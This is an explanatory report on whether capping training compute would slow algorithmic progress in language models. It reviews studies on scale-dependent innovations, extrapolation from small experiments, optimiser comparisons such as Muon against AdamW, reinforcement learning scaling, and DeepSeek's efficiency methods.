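They then trained three designs at a range of sizes: the modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without the four later changes, and an LSTM. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million weights and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted a power law to its best results at each level of compute. Moving from the LSTM to the retro transformer raised the exponent considerably, from 0.067 to 0.089, while the four later changes raised it only slightly further, to 0.093. For the LSTM and the modern transformer, 1 − α/β is about 0.28, so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

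On the fitted curves, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The first figure is the same measurement as the combined gain above, where the loss of 5.3 included an irreducible loss of 1.9. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2017 gives a gain from the transformer of about 77 times, and extrapolating to the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives 352 times, before counting later improvements.

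The other scale-dependent improvement was a change in how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction without running new experiments. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 times at 10²⁴. They assume that developers followed the first rule and then the second, but for many models outsiders don't know which rule the developers used.

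Together, all the improvements made by 2023 give an approximately 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and the scale-invariant improvements about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, each one's share of the progress is calculated from its logarithm. The two scale-dependent improvements, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, therefore account for ln(352 × 3.7)/ln(3,360), or 88 percent, of the progress.

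Progress looks much slower at small scale. For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain over the decade at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would imply. They also show that growing compute can produce apparent progress without any new discovery. In a hypothetical series of ever larger transformers, all built with the same methods, efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of a somewhat simpler transformer. Progress measured against the LSTM would slow as soon as a cap stopped models from growing, even if researchers kept making discoveries as fast as before.

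### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, which used around 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 estimate is for over 100,000 times as much compute, so small errors in the exponents can change it greatly. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they kept the coefficients fixed. The two scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the progress in every case, so that finding is more certain than the size of the total gain.

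The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings at larger sizes might narrow the gap or even change the exponent. They used one-layer LSTMs because these did better than two-layer versions at the sizes they tried, but nobody knows whether that would hold at 2023 scale.

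The study also leaves out many of the improvements developers have made. It uses one dataset, includes no innovations after 2023, and doesn't cover post-training or reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that reasoning was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, and better data may explain part of the difference. Most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, though one newer dataset offers a tenfold gain, according to its creators.

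Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that some of these omissions hide further scale dependence. One example is mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The MIT group gave it a constant gain of 2, taken from earlier literature. Forethought cites two later studies, one estimating a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

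Gains from post-training may depend on scale too. Reinforcement learning can only reward a model for a task it sometimes succeeds at, and a very small model may never succeed. Forethought thinks this probably makes the methods scale-dependent, but knows of no conclusive evidence. Nobody has measured f(C) for reasoning training as the MIT group did for pre-training. Data filtering may instead be more useful at small scale. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering helps when compute is scarce but eventually does harm when compute is plentiful. A cap would do little to reduce the value of such an improvement.

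### The Chicago classification

The other main study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), comes from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. It divides innovations into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at high compute, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale. The researchers first estimated each gain from published results. In the original transformer paper, the smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, while the best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about 23 times as much. A comparison involving the larger transformer gave a factor of about 52. They therefore put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 and classed it as compute-dependent. They also classed mixture of experts as compute-dependent, with a gain of 7 to 11, along with sparse attention, which compares each word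 with only some of the earlier ones, with a gain of 4.8 to 7. The compute-independent innovations had smaller gains, about 1.7 each for rotary position embedding and layer normalisation.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an Epoch AI essay by Josephson (2025), a member of the Chicago group, estimates that "perhaps ~99%" of past gains came from compute-dependent innovations. The share is 86 to 89 percent when calculated with logarithms, as the MIT group did, from the training gains in the Chicago group's list. This is close to the MIT group's figure of 88 percent, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the transformer dominates both calculations and the two groups classify mixture of experts differently.

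Sanderson and colleagues also ran experiments with nanoGPT, a simple program for training small copies of OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million weights for 50,000 steps each, where full training would take about 600,000. They calculated each gain by dividing the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach a given loss by the number the modified model took. The table shows the results.

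| Change to the model | Class | Gain at about 50 million weights | Gain at about 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

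Sanderson and colleagues take this to support their classification, because the two compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model. However, neither reached a gain of 1, so the tests never showed that either one helped. The combined gain of the methods classified as compute-independent almost halved when the model roughly doubled in size. The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent, because both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified model within the same number of steps, which means a gain of at least 1 under the group's own definition. The tests didn't include mixture of experts or compare the transformer with an earlier design, so the most important entries in the classification depend on the literature alone.

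### Did multi-query attention only look minor?

Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, is Josephson's main example of an innovation whose value appeared only with scale. In a transformer, several "attention heads" compare each word with the earlier ones, and each head stores its own information about the text so far. With multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of stored information, which saves memory when the model is running. Josephson writes that the benefits were not obvious at first because researchers tested the method on small models, where memory was not a major concern. As models grew, memory became a bottleneck, and developers of large models such as Google's PaLM adopted the method.

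Multi-query attention is weaker evidence than it seems that the largest gains appear only at large scale. The method is meant to make inference more efficient, but the Chicago experiments measured only training loss, so they could not have detected its main benefit at any model size. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the 2019 paper already reported a twelvefold speedup on a small model, with the time to generate each piece of text falling from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Researchers could also have calculated the memory saving in a larger model with simple arithmetic, since the stored information shrinks by a factor equal to the number of heads. If the method seemed minor in 2019, the reason may be that few people were then paying to run large language models. A cap would not have prevented its discovery, though it might have delayed the need for it.

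Classifying innovations by whether they give larger gains in large models doesn't establish whether researchers need large models to find them. Sanderson and colleagues accept this, and say that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent innovations in small experiments. Josephson, however, says that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. His own examples don't support that for the original ideas. The transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, mixture of experts was already useful in much smaller models in 2017, and multi-query attention first appeared in small ones. The versions in use today probably took larger experiments to develop, but it is unclear how much those refinements added.

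These examples may not be typical, because the biggest single advances are the easiest to notice and so the most likely to come from small experiments. An improvement of 10 or 20 percent is harder to distinguish from chance or the effects of careful tuning, and researchers might need many runs or large ones to establish it.

Josephson discusses an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argued that researchers could extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress had not slowed even though few organisations could afford frontier runs. Josephson replied that the meaning of "small" had changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small compared with training GPT-4, but far beyond what most independent researchers can afford. If he is right, a cap could slow discovery without restricting tiny experiments, but it would have to restrict these medium-sized ones.

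### Two effects of a cap

A cap could reduce the gain from a scale-dependent method, or it could lead researchers to discard the method. Suppose a new design had the same advantage in exponent over today's models as the transformer had over the LSTM, and broke even with today's models at 10²² FLOP. Its gain would then be (C/10²²)^0.28, where C is training compute in FLOP. At 10²⁶ FLOP the gain would be about 13, but under a law that limited training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, it could not exceed about 3.6. At 10²⁰ FLOP the gain would be about 0.28, so the new design would need 3.6 times as much compute as the old one. A laboratory that tested ideas only at that size might well discard it.

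Gundlach and colleagues write that limits on compute could stop developers from benefiting from scale-dependent methods and also stop researchers from discovering them, including methods that worsen performance in small models. They conclude that such limits, whether from regulation or from shortages of energy or chips, might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

The second effect matters less if everyone is under the same limit on training runs and can test ideas close to that limit. A method that helps only above the limit is of no use until the limit rises or somebody breaks it, so missing it does no harm before then. The loss is greater when experiments have to be much smaller than the final run. Under a FLOP cap, for example, a laboratory might put most of its yearly compute allowance into one large model and test its ideas with a thousandth as much. It could then miss a method that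 would have helped the large model considerably.

Some methods are easier to miss than others, as the transformer and the Chinchilla rule show. The transformer's advantage was clear at very small scale. In the MIT tests, the modern transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in a few seconds. Without the four later changes, the factor would still have been about 6, far more than the gain from any other single change in the study. The gain grew with compute, but researchers didn't need a large model to see that the design was promising. The MIT group's final experiments, which detected the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents, took three days on eight V100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017. However, the group already knew which two designs to compare and how to tune at least one of them.

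The Chinchilla rule is a better example of a discovery that needs compute. By the MIT formula, a developer who followed the old rule at 10²⁰ FLOP wasted less than a fifth of the compute, a loss that is easy to overlook. The Chinchilla researchers found the error by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of data. They used about 2,600 times as much compute as the transformer paper, far more than a cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed.

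Even in this case, limited compute was not the only problem. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule to three causes. Kaplan and his colleagues used small models, did not count the weights that convert fragments of text into numbers, and used the same warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises from near zero, for models of every size. A careful researcher could have corrected the last two without a larger budget. How often careful work on small models can replace a large sweep depends on how well results transfer across scale.

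Forethought argues that scale makes good methods easier to notice, and that this matters for policy. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that somebody would soon notice. A government that tried to suppress research while letting training runs grow would therefore make the methods it wanted to suppress easier to discover. If it instead fixed a limit on the size of training runs, the limit would remain effective for longer than is suggested by the usual estimate that compute needs fall threefold each year, and there would be less need to ban research as well.

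The second half of that conclusion is hard to reconcile with the evidence on catch-up. If most progress helped only ever larger models, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability should fall slowly. But MIRI's median estimate is that it fell 16-fold each year from 2023 to 2025. That estimate is noisy, and it includes gains from data, distillation and post-training, which the MIT study leaves out. A regulator still has to worry about those gains. If pre-training gains depend on scale, they may weaken the threshold less, but the other gains could still undermine it.

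### Would progress stop if compute stopped growing?

In an appendix to their paper on self-improving AI, Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models of what better algorithms are worth when compute is fixed. In the usual model,

capability = A × T

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is training compute. Doubling A is then as good as doubling T, and algorithmic progress can continue to raise capability for ever, even if T never changes. The alternative is an extreme form of scale dependence:

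capability = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further, even to 1,000, leaves capability at 100, which is T². If automated researchers suddenly found much better algorithms, they would gain little until they had more compute to run them on.

In this second model, a cap on training compute holds back capability even if it doesn't slow research, because the new methods researchers discover are useless until training compute rises. If T rose from 10 to 20 after A had reached 1,000, capability would jump from 100 to 400 without any further discovery. A government that relaxed a cap after several years might therefore face a larger jump in capability than the increase in compute alone would suggest.

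Cunningham and colleagues offer the second model as an extreme case, but they say the MIT results conclusively rule out the first. The MIT group is more cautious and describes its evidence as extrapolated. The results are evidence against a constant gain for the transformer, but they do not show that capability would hit a ceiling, since some improvements in the MIT study helped equally at every size.

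The appendix also gives a rival explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their employers were building ever larger models. Nobody had much reason to look for methods that would help only with far more compute than anyone owned, and nobody could have tested them. By the same logic, researchers who expected to work under a cap for years would look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for inventors' tendency to concentrate on whatever the available resources make profitable.

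Multi-query attention fits this explanation quite well, since it was available in 2019 but became important once large models ran up against memory limits. The Chinchilla rule fits too, because only a developer planning very large runs had much to gain from balancing model size against training data. The transformer is harder to place because it processed all the words of a text at once, which suited it to large amounts of hardware, but it also brought immediate gains on a single machine.

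The two explanations imply different rates of progress under a cap. If scale dependence reflects how neural networks learn, progress should stay close to the slow rate that the MIT group found for small models. If it reflects what researchers were looking for, that rate underestimates progress under a cap, because it comes from a decade in which the best-funded laboratories had little reason to improve models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. It is hard to tell from past data which explanation is right, because frontier compute grew throughout the period and no leading laboratory spent years working with a fixed amount.

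## Can small experiments show what will work in large models?

No developer has enough computing power to test every idea at full size, so laboratories already choose methods for large models by trying them on small ones. For language models, how well this works depends on the kind of idea and on how carefully researchers adjust the training settings as models grow. Careless adjustment can make a good method seem to stop working at scale.

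### Fitting a curve and extending it

To test a new method, researchers usually use it to train a series of models, sometimes called a scaling ladder, each with more compute than the last. They then fit the usual power law, in which the reducible loss is aC^−α and C is compute, and extend the curve to the size of the final run. They do the same for the old method and compare the two curves to get the compute-equivalent gain. To check the extrapolation, they can leave out the largest one or two models, predict their losses from the others, and compare the predictions with the actual losses.

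Suppose the final run will take 10²⁵ FLOP, and a laboratory trains four models with 1/1,000, 1/300, 1/100 and 1/30 of that amount. Together they take

0.1% + 0.33% + 1% + 3.33% ≈ 4.8%

of the final run's compute. The largest of the four accounts for 70 percent of this cost. Without it, the ladder takes only 1.4 percent, but the laboratory then has to extend the curve a hundredfold instead of thirtyfold. Putting twenty ideas through the full ladder would take almost as much compute as the final run, while trying all twenty on the smallest model would take 2 percent. A laboratory short of compute will therefore want to drop most ideas at the bottom of the ladder, where it may lose a method that helps only larger models.

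Extrapolation confirms large gains much more reliably than small ones. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that estimates of the exponent α for language models go as low as 0.05, at which a 2 percent difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40 percent in compute. By the same arithmetic, a method with a gain of 1.1 lowers the loss by only about half a percent. If the fitted exponent is wrong by 0.002, the estimated gain will be off by about 15 percent in a thirtyfold extrapolation and about 30 percent in a thousandfold one, and both errors are larger than the gain itself.

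### Settings that change with size

A new method rarely works well with the old training settings, or hyperparameters. These include the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the model processes between changes to its weights) and weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. The best values also change with model size. If the laboratory in the example tried ten learning rates on each of its four models, the ladder would use 48 percent as much compute as the final run, instead of 4.8 percent. If it could try all ten on the smallest model only and calculate the best rates for the larger ones from the result, the ladder would use 5.7 percent.

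Greg Yang and colleagues made this calculation possible with µTransfer, a method they developed in 2021 and 2022 using a set of scaling rules called the maximal update parametrisation, or µP. The rules are designed so that each training step changes the output of every layer by about the same amount, however wide the network is. With AdamW, the standard optimiser (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights), each weight changes by roughly the learning rate η. In a layer with d inputs, the effects of d such changes add up, and they tend to be in the same direction, so the output changes by about ηd. To keep that constant, η has to be proportional to 1/d. A developer who has tuned the learning rate on a network 256 units wide can then use a sixteenth of that rate on one 4,096 units wide.

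Later researchers extended the rules to depth by multiplying the output of each block of layers by 1/L in a network L layers deep. Qiu and colleagues derived versions for several newer optimisers. They tuned learning rates on transformers with 3 layers and used them in transformers with up to 192 layers, and got better results than when they left the network and the rates unscaled.

The theory behind µP describes networks that become infinitely wide while the number of training steps stays fixed, whereas developers train larger models for longer. When Qiu and colleagues did the same, µP's rules still gave nearly the best learning rate over an eightfold increase in width. But a larger study they cite, of the optimiser Adam, found that µP can set the rate considerably too high. Qiu and colleagues advise more careful tests when the width changes by more than a factor of ten. For some optimisers,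 the best rate also drifted with width until they added a step that fixes the size of each update exactly.

### Muon, from a speedrun to very large models

The optimiser Muon shows that an idea from small models can carry over to much larger ones. It became known in 2024 through the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-like model to a set loss as fast as possible on one server. AdamW scales the change to each weight separately, but Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Gradients show how to change the weights to reduce the loss, and Muon averages the recent ones into a matrix M. This matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists how strongly M acts in each direction. Muon drops Σ and applies UVᵀ, so that a few strong directions no longer dominate the update. It approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications.

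To use Muon in much larger models, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had to add weight decay and carefully adjust the size of the updates, according to *MuonAll* (2025). It then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active at a time, on 5.7 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Moonshot later used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. The method therefore works in models thousands of times larger than those in the speedrun, but measuring how much compute it saves at that size would take a second run with AdamW.

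Estimates of the saving come from smaller models and disagree with one another. Qiu and colleagues report that Moonshot found Muon twice as fast as AdamW in models from 400 million to 1.5 billion weights. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues suspected that claims like this came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Many studies had copied GPT-3's settings, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights.

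Wen and colleagues compared ten optimisers with AdamW. For six combinations of model size and amount of data, they adjusted one setting at a time until no change helped. For six more, they adjusted only the settings whose best values had shifted. They then fitted a formula to all twelve and used it to choose the settings for models with 1.2 billion weights. To check the formula, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the formula's settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

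After this tuning, no optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast in models with 130 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues extended the curves to 7 billion weights and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at that size.

Qiu and colleagues found a different trend. They tuned each optimiser on a model with 190 million weights and calculated the settings for larger ones, using µP for the learning rate and making weight decay proportional to 1/width. Muon then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion weights. When they left the settings unchanged as the models grew, Muon's advantage quickly disappeared. Even with the scaling rules that suit AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast in the largest model.

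Weight decay may explain part of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues rescaled Muon's weight decay with model size. Wen and colleagues did not, because the learning rate was the only Muon setting that seemed to need changing with size in their search. At 1.2 billion weights, they ran their full check only for AdamW. The two studies used different data and batch sizes, which may also have contributed.

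At Nvidia, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) have since tested Muon on two larger mixture-of-experts models in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. One had 30 billion weights (3 billion active) and the other had 72 billion (8 billion active), and training used up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on both. This is hard to reconcile with the predicted reversal at 7 billion weights, although the comparison isn't a clean test of that prediction. The models had a different design and were trained with batches of at least 25 million tokens, and AdamW performs poorly with very large batches. Khona and colleagues also chose Muon's learning rates by matching the size of its updates to AdamW's, a shortcut that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect.

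| Study | Model size | Muon's speed relative to AdamW | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, as reported by Qiu and colleagues | 400 million to 1.5 billion | about 2 | steady |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | about 1.4 falling to 1.1 | falling |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 | steady |
| Khona and colleagues | 30 and 72 billion, 3 and 8 billion active | no factor given, lower loss | not measured |

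*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) adds a third possible trend, from theory. It derives a steeper scaling exponent for Muon in a simplified learning problem, so Muon's advantage would grow with compute. Other optimisers needn't behave the same way. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Adam's advantage over a simpler, older optimiser stayed about the same at every size tested.

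Poor tuning can also exaggerate a gain in small models. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) tested a different form of weight decay for Muon on models with 1.9 to 15 million active weights. The change gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.52 when both versions used the same settings, but only 1.03 when each was tuned separately. That second gain grew with model size. Without separate tuning, an experimenter would have expected far too much of this method. Even with it, they might have discarded the method before seeing whether it became useful in larger models.

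Small models were enough to discover Muon, which matters more to a laboratory under a cap than the dispute over the method's exact gain. Wen and colleagues did their experiments on chips roughly equal to 12 H100s. Their largest runs trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 193 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, each of these runs takes 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about five days on eight H100s running at 40 percent of top speed. But the full set of comparisons took many runs and still left room for disagreement about a gain of 10 to 40 percent.

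### When small runs mislead

Some problems become serious only in larger models. Khona and colleagues found one in SOAP, another optimiser that works on whole matrices. To save time, its standard version updates part of its calculation only every ten steps or so, and each update leaves out the latest gradient. In a model with 621 million weights, trained with very large batches, this made the loss jump repeatedly early in training, but the model recovered. In a model with 8 billion weights, the same fault made training diverge. Updating at every step, with the latest gradient included, solved the problem.

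The smaller model had shown a warning sign, but a researcher who looked only at its final loss could have missed it. Small models can sometimes show clearer signs if researchers deliberately train them under harsher settings. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues, 2023) showed that raising the learning rate can make small models reproduce instabilities known from large ones. Researchers can then study the cause and test remedies with little compute. This works best for problems they already know about, since they have to know what to provoke and what to measure.

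Shortening the experiments is risky too. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in training, when the learning rate falls, so a laboratory that stops runs early to save compute may choose the wrong one. The ranking also depends on the amount of data. The Chinchilla rule recommends about 20 tokens of training data per weight. Muon did best at one to four times that amount, but SOAP and an optimiser called Kron overtook it at eight times or more. Developers often train on far more data than the rule recommends. To match a final run at eight times the recommended amount, each small model needs eight times as much compute.

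Efficiency per token can also differ from efficiency on real hardware. Wen and colleagues counted the tokens needed to reach a given loss, because good engineering can keep the extra work of these optimisers below 10 percent. But Muon needs whole matrices, which large training runs split across many chips, and small models can show little about the extra work this causes. *Dion* (2025), a paper on a rival optimiser, discusses an estimate that Muon would add only 0.5 percent to the compute for a model the size of Llama 3, with 405 billion weights. It warns that the estimate assumes no duplicated work, which the distributed version of Muon then in use could not avoid. Khona and colleagues had to develop a new way of dividing the work between chips.

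### From loss to useful skills

Most of these experiments predict loss, but developers care about what the model can do. In models with up to 520 million weights, Wen and colleagues found that improvements in loss closely matched improvements on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon still had a lower loss than AdamW, but it averaged 67.0 percent on ten benchmarks, compared with AdamW's 67.2 percent. A 1.1-fold gain in compute was evidently too small to show up in these scores.

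In the larger Nvidia model, Muon raised the average coding score from 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the average mathematics score from 84.0 to 80.8, even though its overall loss was lower. These are single runs, so chance may account for some of the difference. Still, even when a curve correctly predicts a large model's loss, a developer may not know whether the model will be better at a particular task. This is difficult to test on small models when they can barely do the task.

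### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to study on a small scale. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) systematically tried to predict its results. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems with checkable answers. For comparison, they cite 100,000 GPU-hours on older chips for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, equal to 3.75 percent of the compute used to pre-train that model.

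A share of problems solved cannot rise above 100 percent, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. A change in method can raise the ceiling or help the model reach the same ceiling with less compute.

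In an invented example, two methods both start at a score of 0.2, with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 3,000. After 1,000 hours, the first method scores 0.35 and the second 0.30. After 16,000 hours, the first scores 0.48 and the second 0.54. A laboratory that compared only the scores after 1,000 hours would choose the first method, even though the second does better with more compute. It could avoid this mistake by fitting the curves correctly.

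Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in practice. Small batches did better than large ones at first but worse later. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. Most other choices, including several that researchers had expected to raise the ceiling, mainly changed how quickly the model approached it.

They first tested each choice for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some variants became unstable beyond that. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 hours closely predicted the second half of these runs. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours predicted the result at 100,000.

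These extrapolations are by a factor of two, compared with thirtyfold in the pre-training example. They also follow the same model through a longer run, so they don't show that results from a small model can predict what a large one will learn. Khatri and colleagues also applied the recipe to a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout. Training remained stable, and a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted performance at 45,000. But each model needed its own curve. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

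One of their tests shows how results from a small base model can be misleading. During reinforcement learning, separate programs generate the model's answers and update its weights, and slight differences in how they round numbers can disrupt training. Using more precise numbers in the final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 under the original recipe. Removing this fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model, so a laboratory that tested only that model might have dropped it, but the fix still helped in the larger Scout model.

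The experiments also have a minimum useful size. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because early results made the curves unreliable. Three repeats of the same recipe suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling. On an eight-chip server, 1,500 GPU-hours take about eight days, a 4,000-hour test takes three weeks, and a 16,000-hour run takes twelve weeks. The whole study would take nearly six years, or longer on H100s, which are slower than GB200s. Other laboratories can use the curve-fitting method without repeating the study, but each serious comparison would still take weeks on such a server.

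Predictions of how well a model will handle new kinds of problem remain weaker. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on 1,000 problems held back from the training set, which resemble the training problems. Results on a separate mathematics contest followed a similar trend. With small batches, though, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while scores on the held-back problems kept rising.

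### Which ideas need a larger test?

Changes to numerics, meaning how chips store and calculate numbers, take little compute to test when they only rearrange a calculation. Changes that introduce rounding errors are harder to test, because an error may be harmless in a short run but build up in a longer one. It may also matter in one model and not in another, as happened with the precision fix for reinforcement learning. Results for optimisers transfer fairly well to larger models if researchers rescale the settings, but faults like SOAP's make it worthwhile to test on a model with billions of weights.

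Small experiments seem useful for choosing between datasets. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI's project *DataDecide* found that ranking datasets by their results on one small model usually identified the better of two for a model with a billion weights. Fitting curves through results from several model sizes did no better for the same compute. But a large model may exhaust the best data and have to repeat it, while a small one sees each text only once. Xin's experiments on Muon deal with this by keeping the amount of repetition the same at every size. Without that precaution, small experiments can favour a selection of excellent text that is too small for the final run.

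Small experiments have a mixed record of predicting which changes to network design will work in large models. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google retested many published changes to the transformer and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. Much of what fails to transfer may therefore never have worked outside the original set-up. A year later, Yi Tay and colleagues, also at Google, compared designs over a range of sizes and found that which one was best could depend on size. A small test is usually enough to spot a design with a large advantage, but choosing between close competitors requires tests at a series of increasing sizes.

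| Kind of idea | What small experiments can usually settle | What needs a larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Numerics | Whether a rearranged calculation gives the same result | Whether rounding errors upset long runs or large models |
| Optimisers | Whether a method helps, once tuned | The exact gain, stability, and cost on many chips |
| Data | Which of two datasets is better | The effect of repeating scarce data, and skills that small models lack |
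| Network design | Large advantages | Close contests, and designs that help only at scale |
| Reinforcement learning | Little, unless runs last long enough to fit a curve | The ceiling, and whether a recipe suits a larger base model |

These larger tests are still small compared with a frontier training run. Training a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or half a percent of the 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier example. A server with eight H100s would need nearly six months to do this. The fault in SOAP appeared early in training, so part of such a run would have been enough to find it, but a laboratory with one server could run very few such checks in a year.

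## What have laboratories with little compute achieved?

Some laboratories already work with far less compute than the leaders, because they cannot afford more or because the US government restricts the sale of advanced chips to their country. They are the closest thing to a natural experiment on compute caps, and several have made important discoveries. But they did so while they could copy richer laboratories that were further ahead, which they could no longer do if a cap applied to everyone.

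### DeepSeek's methods

DeepSeek, the best-known case, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund called High-Flyer and has committed to releasing all its models openly, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China after the first US export controls, with slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several ways of getting more out of such hardware.

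Multi-head latent attention saves memory when a model is running. A transformer normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token of text so far. DeepSeek's models store one much smaller set and reconstruct the keys and values from it. They need 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*. At those rates, a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 33 or 52, so the same chips can serve more users.

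In its mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek made the experts (the parts of the network that each token can pass through) smaller and used more of them at a time. A model that uses 2 of 16 experts for each token has 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four and using 8 of the resulting 64 gives about 4.4 billion combinations for roughly the same amount of calculation, so the experts can specialise more narrowly. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

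To save computing time, DeepSeek did most of the heavy calculations in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Its chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, but rounding errors can ruin training. DeepSeek reduced the errors by scaling small blocks of numbers separately, so that one very large value would not make all the others less precise.

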